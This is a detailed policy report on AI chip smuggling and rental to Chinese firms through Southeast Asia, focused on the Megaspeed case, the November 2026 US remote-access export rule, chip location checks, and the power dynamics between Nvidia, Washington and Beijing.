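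Chip smuggling grew from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025 because it is profitable. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and selling them isn't illegal in China. The main risk falls on people outside China. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Trump administration has charged seventeen defendants in six smuggling investigations.

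### Do other estimates agree?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated AI chip smuggling in 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians and 90% ranges.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
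| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the disagreement between the estimates is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumed more H100s and fewer A100s in 2024 than CNAS did, and more Blackwells in 2025 than ChinaTalk did. The estimates' agreement on how many chips were smuggled is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for counting dealers.

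Trade data provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. In Epoch AI's two largest cases, an H100-equivalent cost about $17,000, so $3.2 billion would buy about 190,000 of them. The true number would be lower if some of the servers had no AI chips, or if importers declared the higher Chinese resale price. But Malaysia is only one route, so the gap fits a total in the hundreds of thousands much better than one in the tens of thousands.

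Tracing individual shipments turns up far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, or less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. Most of the trade is clearly either missing from public records or described too vaguely to recognise.

The total could also be much higher. *No Red Flags* reported 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, which would amount to between 1 million and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on how many were Blackwells. That is well above Epoch AI's median estimate, though it could include chips that arrived in 2026.

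### What is known about Megaspeed

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg (2026). Scrutiny of Jensen Huang's ties to her led him to resign as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, though he returned 11 days later. Many claims about the company are still unproven.

| Subject | Established | Alleged or unknown |
|---|---|---|
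| Purchases | Customs data record imports of 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025 | How many more chips it ordered or received |
| Location | Nvidia counted equipment equal to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites | That the other 50,000 went to China |
| Customers | An Alibaba subsidiary paid in advance for computing capacity | Who used the capacity, and for what |
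| Legal position | The US opened a criminal investigation and later blacklisted the company | That anyone committed a crime |

The missing 50,000 GPUs could have an innocent explanation, such as storage or a site that Nvidia didn't visit. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) cited a report that US officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre. Leaving chips unused during a shortage is suspicious, but those chips hadn't been sent to China.

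The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and American and Singaporean officials inspected it and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead. As of 1 December 2026 there were no public charges or court filings, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

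Singapore has investigated whether someone gave false destinations for servers shipped through it to Malaysia, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips later left the country. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said before the latest reports that it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware.

Bloomberg has also reported that two Chinese companies installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. If so, restricted chips reached that site, but her link to it doesn't show that Megaspeed supplied them.

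Megaspeed's internal records from 2024 and 2025 show more about its rental business than about smuggling. They list $13.3 billion in contracts, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), a Reuters story whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. That total includes deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as equipment, so it doesn't measure chip purchases. Nothing in the records shows hardware reaching China.

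### Why renting abroad was legal

American export rules were written for things that cross a border. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that they didn't cover computing capacity supplied through a cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Singaporean company could therefore buy GPUs for its Malaysian data centre and rent them to the Chinese company Alibaba, which would receive the models it trained there but not the chips.

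The rules since 2023 restricted shipping chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, or buying them on its behalf, but renting could be hard to distinguish from buying. Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, placed a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion with Megaspeed for 615 computing systems. Another record shows an order of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both amounts come to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests that the deposit covered the full price of the equipment and that a Chinese company therefore paid for chips it could not legally have bought.

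Chinese subsidiaries may also have bought chips directly. The Trump administration left an opening for such sales when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and the opening lasted about a year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. It isn't clear how many chips they bought this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) closed the opening in its May 2026 guidance, but let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had.

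### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Nobody publishes a reliable total. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100-equivalents is very uncertain, but the few known contracts make it plausible.

Apex alone had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for capacity in Southeast Asia. That would pay for about 1,200 systems at $3.45 million each. The price suggests that each system is a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, in which case Apex was paying for about 88,000 GPUs, or 220,000 H100-equivalents. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that Apex's agreements run through 2028, so some of this capacity may not have been delivered yet.

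Other Chinese companies, including ByteDance, rent too. Fortune (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their data that March to build AI models, and planned to take the finished models home.

Southeast Asia has enough chips to support rentals on this scale. *The Data Center Empire in Malaysia* (2026), a pseudonymous newsletter, estimates from trade data that Singapore and Malaysia imported $13 billion to $15 billion of Nvidia GPUs in the first four months of 2026, enough for 0.5 to 0.7 gigawatts of data centres. If the GPUs are Blackwells, they amount to 600,000 to 850,000 H100-equivalents. American cloud companies also build in Malaysia, so an unknown share of these chips serves customers outside China.

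If ChinaTalk is right, Chinese companies rented about a million H100-equivalents while China contained 1.8 million, a quarter of them smuggled. Rented and smuggled chips would then make up 52% of the compute available to China. Without the rentals, the share would be 25%, so it depends heavily on the rental estimate, which is the least certain of these numbers.

### Does renting leave Washington with leverage?

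Nvidia sees renting chips outside China to Chinese companies as part of keeping America's lead in AI, according to Thairath Online. A stronger argument for renting is that access can be cut off. Suppose a Chinese lab uses 200,000 H100-equivalents for a year and then loses access. If the chips last five years, the lab has had only a fifth of the compute it would have got by smuggling them into China, and the owner can rent them to someone else. Cloud companies can also check who their customers are, whereas nobody outside China can check who is using a chip inside the country.

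A lab that rents chips still gets the compute, even if its access can be cut off later, and nobody can take back a model once it has finished training. The threat of a cut-off works best against a company that runs its products on rented chips, because its customers would notice immediately. Washington worries most about training, but the threat does little against a lab that needs the chips for a six-month training run, unless the cut-off comes before the run ends.

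The US government also has to be willing and able to act. It had no general rule against renting until November 2026, and it blacklisted Apex only after Alibaba's subsidiary had been paying for capacity for some time. The contracts in Megaspeed's records don't identify the final users, so checking customers works only if someone finds out who uses the capacity as well as who signs the contract.

Renting seems better for the United States than smuggling, but worse than restricted buyers having no access. Buyers who can't rent may still get compute in other ways, however. A company that can rent Blackwells legally has little reason to pay double for smuggled ones, so closing the rental market will probably make smuggling more profitable. It will also send some orders to Huawei, though Huawei can't currently fill the orders it has.

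### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect on publication three days later. An exporter now needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will judge each application individually.

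Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as a combined processing score of 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The threshold is about four racks of Blackwells, or a tenth of the cluster on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. Apex's order for 440 systems would be about a hundred times the threshold if each system is a full rack. The rule adds together data centres that are linked to share work, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a large training run among connected buildings. It could still stay under the limit by running inference at many small, separate sites.

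A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence to continue. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weak for one that already has all the chips it wants. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies later, even if it bought its chips to serve other customers.

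Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which posts or products to show, are exempt. The exemption covers a large part of ByteDance's ordinary business. But the same GPUs can train a language model, so enforcing the exemption requires knowing what a customer runs on them as well as who the customer is.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers diversion more likely. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without a licence, while a local neocloud has to apply for one. The rule may reduce smuggling, and it will also give American companies more of these countries' compute.

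Data centres, chip exporters and foreign factories must investigate their customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country indirectly owns them. A proper check would easily have linked Apex to Alibaba. A company whose real owner appears in no public record would be harder to spot, and the business selling to it has little reason to look hard.

The rule also makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to get advanced chips made abroad by passing them off as less powerful ones. This addresses the gap Huawei used to get its dies from TSMC. Finally, the rule repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, so buyers in most other countries no longer depend on the US government choosing not to enforce it.

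Companies may challenge parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Wiley notes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without fully reversing it. BIS still regulates the movement of chips and restricts rentals through those controls, so a Chinese company renting chips that never left the United States seems to fall outside the new licence requirement.

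### A law on remote access, and checks on where chips are

The Remote Access Security Act would deal with that gap by extending export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler introduced the bill in 2025 and the House has passed it, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A law would give BIS clearer authority than a reinterpretation of its own rules, and a later administration couldn't repeal it without Congress. The main objection is that cloud companies serve many small customers who pose no risk, so a law without a threshold like BIS's could create a lot of paperwork for little benefit and push foreign customers toward other suppliers.

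Some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips after they are sold. One way to do this would be for a chip to answer a coded message from a trusted server whose location is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

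If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. A slow response is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network congestion can also delay responses from nearby chips.

Opponents can argue that any feature that reports a chip's location gives hackers something to attack, and that foreign buyers will suspect it could also switch the chip off. That suspicion would help Huawei sell its chips once it has enough to export. Chips already in use might lack the hardware to report their location securely, so tracking could miss many of them for years.

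Location checks would have helped in the Megaspeed case by showing Nvidia early on which of the 136,000 GPUs had stopped responding from Southeast Asia. They would not have shown that customers in China were using GPUs that stayed in Malaysia.

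## How do Nvidia and governments exert power over each other?

The US government can halt Nvidia's foreign sales, but its own AI plans and much of the American stock market depend on Nvidia's chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, got much of what he wanted on China in 2025, though it is unclear how much of this was his doing. In November 2026 President Trump helped him recover his job after a scandal, and within weeks Congress was preparing to take some export decisions away from the president. Beijing also has power over Nvidia because it decides which of the company's chips may enter China.

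### Why Washington needs Nvidia

The Energy Department's largest AI supercomputer, now under construction at Argonne National Laboratory, will use 100,000 Nvidia chips. For most foreign buyers, the AI packages that the Trump administration promotes also start with Nvidia's products. A Fortune essay, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), concludes that a government in this position is "poorly placed to police that company". Any penalty that slowed Nvidia's deliveries would also hurt American labs and the government's own projects.

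Nvidia's share price gives politicians another reason for caution. When the company announced Huang's return on 23 November, its shares rose about 34% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 5% (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Asked whether the market's earlier fall had influenced him, Trump said "Probably so", but added that the long term mattered more (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

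Nvidia also lobbies in the ordinary way. In June 2026 it hired a former Intel executive, Bruce Andrews, to run its government affairs, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Hires Former Intel Executive Bruce Andrews To Lead Government Affairs*. But few lobbyists have nearly as much access to the president as Huang. He confirmed to senators that he gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nobody has shown that he received a policy in return.

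### Did Huang change the policy in 2025?

Huang was in contact with Trump or his officials around each of the year's three main decisions on China, but each decision has other possible explanations.

| Month | Huang's contact | What Washington did | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago | Reportedly shelved limits on the H20, then imposed them | Concern about Chinese supercomputers |
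| July | Meeting with Trump | Said it would license the H20 again | A trade deal with Beijing |
| December | Lobbying in Washington on the 3rd | Approved the H200 on the 8th | Support from a White House adviser; a 25% cut of sales |

The administration's decision to restrict the H20 in April is the best evidence that access wasn't enough. TweakTown's *NVIDIA can still sell H20 AI GPUs to China* relays an NPR report that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the chip after the dinner and a promise of new investment in American data centres.

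The H20's return in July followed more lobbying. Nvidia says Huang met Trump in Washington and government officials in Beijing that month. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* cites the Congressional Research Service as saying that Huang's advocacy and direct talks with Trump appear to have contributed to the chip's return.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different explanation, saying the United States had used the H20 restriction as a bargaining tool in trade talks in May and June, after which Washington eased some export controls and Beijing eased its limits on rare earths, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). But in April, officials had told Nvidia that the restriction was meant to keep the chip out of Chinese supercomputers and would last "for the indefinite future". Either the government later traded away a security measure, or security was never the main reason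 for it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that such controls "should not be up for negotiation".

Huang's influence is easiest to see in the administration's reasoning. According to Rhodium Group, officials argued that a fixed limit on chip performance would give Huawei the Chinese market as soon as its chips reached that limit. Huang had been making much the same argument, but officials could have found it convincing without him, or used it to justify a trade concession they had already decided to make.

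Five days before Trump approved the H200, Huang was in Washington lobbying Congress and the administration (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang courts Washington amid China chip export debate*). Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* credits the approval to campaigning by Huang and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, but gives no evidence that they changed Trump's mind. Trump refused to allow the B30A, the more powerful chip proposed for China.

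Huang's access to Trump probably helped most when Trump already had another reason to agree. It also mattered more because nobody else clearly controlled the policy. Fortune (2025) reported that Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the controls, told a conference in July 2025 that there was "no real leadership on this issue with the White House". Officials had no settled policy to defend, so they had less basis for resisting a chief executive who could take his case directly to the president.

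### What Washington can do to Nvidia

Export licences are the government's quickest means of pressure. The H20 halt cost Nvidia billions of dollars and required no new law or court case. Denying licences for China would cost Nvidia much less today, since licensed sales there were about 2% of its revenue in the October quarter. But BIS can require licences for other countries, as it did in November for five countries where it feared diversion.

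Tariffs could do more damage, because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The current 25% tariff exempts chips for American data centres. Without that exemption, the tariff would apply to most of Nvidia's business, but American labs and cloud companies would pay much of it. A president who wants those companies to build quickly can't easily remove the exemption.

The government has less power as a customer. The 100,000 chips for Argonne are under 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, and other buyers would take them.

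Antitrust law works more slowly but could change how Nvidia sells. The Justice Department has been investigating the company's business practices for years, according to Hess (2026), in *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*. Two newer inquiries concern particular deals:

- Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open AI models, for $12.9 billion. The department is asking whether this would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).
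- Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a designer of inference chips, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross. The department is examining whether Nvidia arranged the deal this way to avoid an antitrust review, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

Owning Hugging Face could strengthen CUDA's lock-in if Nvidia made new models run best on its own chips. But open models are files that anyone may copy, so developers could move theirs to another site. The Groq inquiry matters because companies must notify the government before large acquisitions, but Nvidia might get much the same result without notice through a licence and new hires.

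The inquiry into Nvidia's wider practices matters most for sales. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* mentions concerns about pressure on customers. When chips are scarce, Nvidia wouldn't need to threaten anyone openly, because buyers may avoid rivals' products for fear of losing their place in the queue. If the government sued and won, a court could forbid Nvidia from rewarding loyalty with earlier deliveries or demanding the kind of exclusivity OpenAI promised for its Ohio campus. So far, these investigations have not found that Nvidia broke the law.

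### Can a government that takes a cut still say no?

*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* argues that the 15% share of H20 sales gave Washington a financial stake in sales it was supposed to restrict. The government already had a smaller stake, because it taxes Nvidia's profits wherever the chips go. Unlike that tax, the tariff on H200s applies to chips bound for China but not to those for American data centres.

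The table shows who gets what from a $30,000 chip that costs $7,500 to make, assuming Nvidia pays the tariff and the standard 21% tax on its remaining profit.

| | Sold to an American data centre | Sold in China |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff | $0 | $7,500 |
| Profit tax | $4,725 | $3,150 |
| Government's total | $4,725 | $10,650 |
| Nvidia's profit after tax | $17,775 | $11,850 |

If an American and a Chinese buyer are competing for the same chip, selling it to the Chinese buyer earns the government $5,925 more and Nvidia $5,925 less. Supporters of the charge can argue that it makes Nvidia prefer American customers without a rule giving them priority. Critics can reply that it makes the government, which decides on the licence, prefer the sale to China.

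The payments are too small to give the US government a strong budgetary reason to allow the sales. Even if China bought $50 billion of chips a year, Huang's estimate for an open market, a 25% tariff would raise $12.5 billion, or about a quarter of 1% of federal revenue. The greater risk is that a president who has presented the payments as a good deal for taxpayers would find it politically awkward to stop the sales, even if new evidence showed they were helping China's military.

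The charge on chip sales has given Washington a conflict of interest, but so far it has not controlled Washington's decisions. The government still bars sales of Blackwell chips to China, although a 25% share of those sales would be worth much more than its share of H200 sales. The November rule on renting chips abroad is a weaker test of whether revenue drives policy, because the government collected no tariff on those chips.

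Trump also has a personal stake in Nvidia, owning between $12.5 million and $58 million of its shares at the end of 2025, according to Gioino. A 34% rise like November's would add roughly $4 million to $20 million to a holding that size. The White House says outside advisers run his investments without his direction, and nothing in his disclosures contradicts this. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, objects that a president can still pursue policies that raise the value of shares he knows he owns.

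### Beijing's hold on the company

China can put the most pressure on Nvidia by keeping its chips out, as it did with most of the H200s that Washington approved. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would license the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China also summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Even without a ban, such a summons would make Chinese companies that depend on official goodwill hesitate to place large orders.

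In a separate antitrust case, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the terms China set when it approved Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Those terms included supplying Chinese customers fairly. American export controls forbid Nvidia to sell those customers its best products, so complying with one government's rules could mean breaking the other's. The regulator didn't explain the violation in detail, and it announced the finding during trade talks between the US and China, which suggests that the announcement was partly a bargaining move.

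A fine would probably matter less to Nvidia than losing customers. Chinese antitrust fines can reach 10% of a year's sales. If the regulator counted only Nvidia's sales in China, which were $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, the maximum fine would be about $1.7 billion, less than three days of Nvidia's revenue in the October 2025 quarter.

Nvidia has courted Beijing much as it has courted Washington. In April 2025 Huang told senior Chinese officials that the company would "unswervingly serve the Chinese market". But Beijing's threats matter less to Nvidia as it sells less in China, so each American restriction on those sales also reduces China's leverage over the company. China can still press Washington directly, as it did with rare earths, and ask for chips as part of a settlement.

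### Eleven days without Huang

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November 2026, after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. US intelligence reportedly suspects her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. AP could not independently confirm the reports on the day he resigned (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*, 2026). He has since acknowledged the relationship but says he never gave her confidential information and didn't believe she was a spy.

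On 17 November Harvey Jones, the board's chair, said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the directors voted unanimously to bring him back.

Trump had intervened in between. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026), reported that he decided to help Huang despite his security agencies' concerns and asked Vice President JD Vance to work with the board. Trump told CNBC that he had "convinced" the directors. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that he dialled into their meeting.

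Nvidia confirmed in its statement that the board relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government" in deciding that Huang posed no security risk. It didn't name the officials. The president has no formal say in who runs Nvidia, but his administration decides on the company's licences and investigates its customers, so the directors had good reason to want the administration's assurance before they voted.

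That assurance may be weak evidence. Orton (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law. Yet CBS News reported that Huang told senators he couldn't recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about smuggling, and that to his knowledge no law enforcement agency had asked him to preserve or hand over records. Investigators who haven't questioned Huang may still have good evidence from elsewhere, but saying they have no evidence against him is weaker than saying an investigation has cleared him.

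The scandal changed how Nvidia oversees its exports. In June, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that it was unclear whether reports of smuggling had led the board to look more closely at Nvidia's customers. The board now has a National Security and Export Control Committee made up entirely of independent directors. A new chief compliance officer will report to another board committee, so staff can raise concerns about a sale without going through Huang, the chief executive. Nvidia hasn't said whether the new committee or the officer can block a sale he wants.

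### What Nvidia knows about its chips

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them.

Jensen Huang's Senate testimony shows how much more Nvidia can learn about its customers than regulators can. He said he first heard in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia's staff later inspected Megaspeed's data centres, where chips often stayed in boxes for weeks or months, and got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look in every box. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then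 put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025.

By his account, Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, so it was still going on when Nvidia cut off her company, Megaspeed. This suggests that the relationship didn't protect Megaspeed completely. It could still have delayed the cutoff, because Nvidia kept Megaspeed as a customer for at least five months after Jensen Huang learned of the investigation. He told neither the board nor the government about the relationship. No published finding shows that it affected a sale.

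Nvidia also has limited knowledge of who uses its chips. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent them out, Huang said the final users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Invoices are of little help in tracing the chips, since customers billed in Singapore mostly have them shipped elsewhere.

Nvidia says it has built a tool called Fleet Intelligence that helps check where chips are. Huang warned that some customers and countries wouldn't accept it. If only Nvidia sees the results, regulators will depend on it to report problems with its own buyers, and it could lose a sale each time it does. Huang promised the committee that Nvidia would share information with the government. A legal duty to report would be more reliable than a promise, particularly if it also applied to AMD and Google.

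### Should Congress review chip licences?

Congress can demand documents and testimony, but that doesn't stop a sale. After Trump approved H200 sales to China, lawmakers called the decision a stark reversal of his earlier policy and questioned it in a letter, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China*. BIS later licensed the chips. Senior Democrats opened another inquiry into the administration's dealings with Nvidia on the day Huang resigned, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear on 17 December.

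New laws would have more effect. By 8 December the House had added three bills to its annual defence bill (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026), and Congress was on track to pass them within days. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Chip Security Act is meant to prevent chip diversion, and the Match Act covers chipmaking machines.

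Anger at Huang helped advance the package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). It wasn't the only cause, since the bills had been in the works for months and Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Huang's influence with Trump did not prevent this, and senators attacked him partly for his close ties to the president.

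The Blackwell ban wouldn't immediately reduce Nvidia's legal sales, because the US government already refuses to license those chips for China. It would mainly stop the president from offering them in trade talks or approving them after a conversation with Huang. The H200 is a generation older, so BIS could keep licensing it.

Congress could also review licences one at a time. As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act (H.R. 6875) would have given Congress a set period to block a licence by joint resolution, as it can with large arms sales. But the president can veto such a resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. A stricter law could forbid each sale unless Congress approved it, so either house could stop a sale by not acting.

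Requiring Congress to approve licences would make private access to the president much less valuable, since Nvidia would also have to persuade a majority in each house, largely in public. It would also slow sales. Nvidia replaces its best chip every year or so, and a licence that waited months for a vote might arrive after the buyer had lost interest. Members of Congress also have their own reasons to favour or punish a company, including donations and jobs in their districts. Voting on every small order would waste their time, so review makes most sense for large sales and for decisions to allow a more powerful chip.
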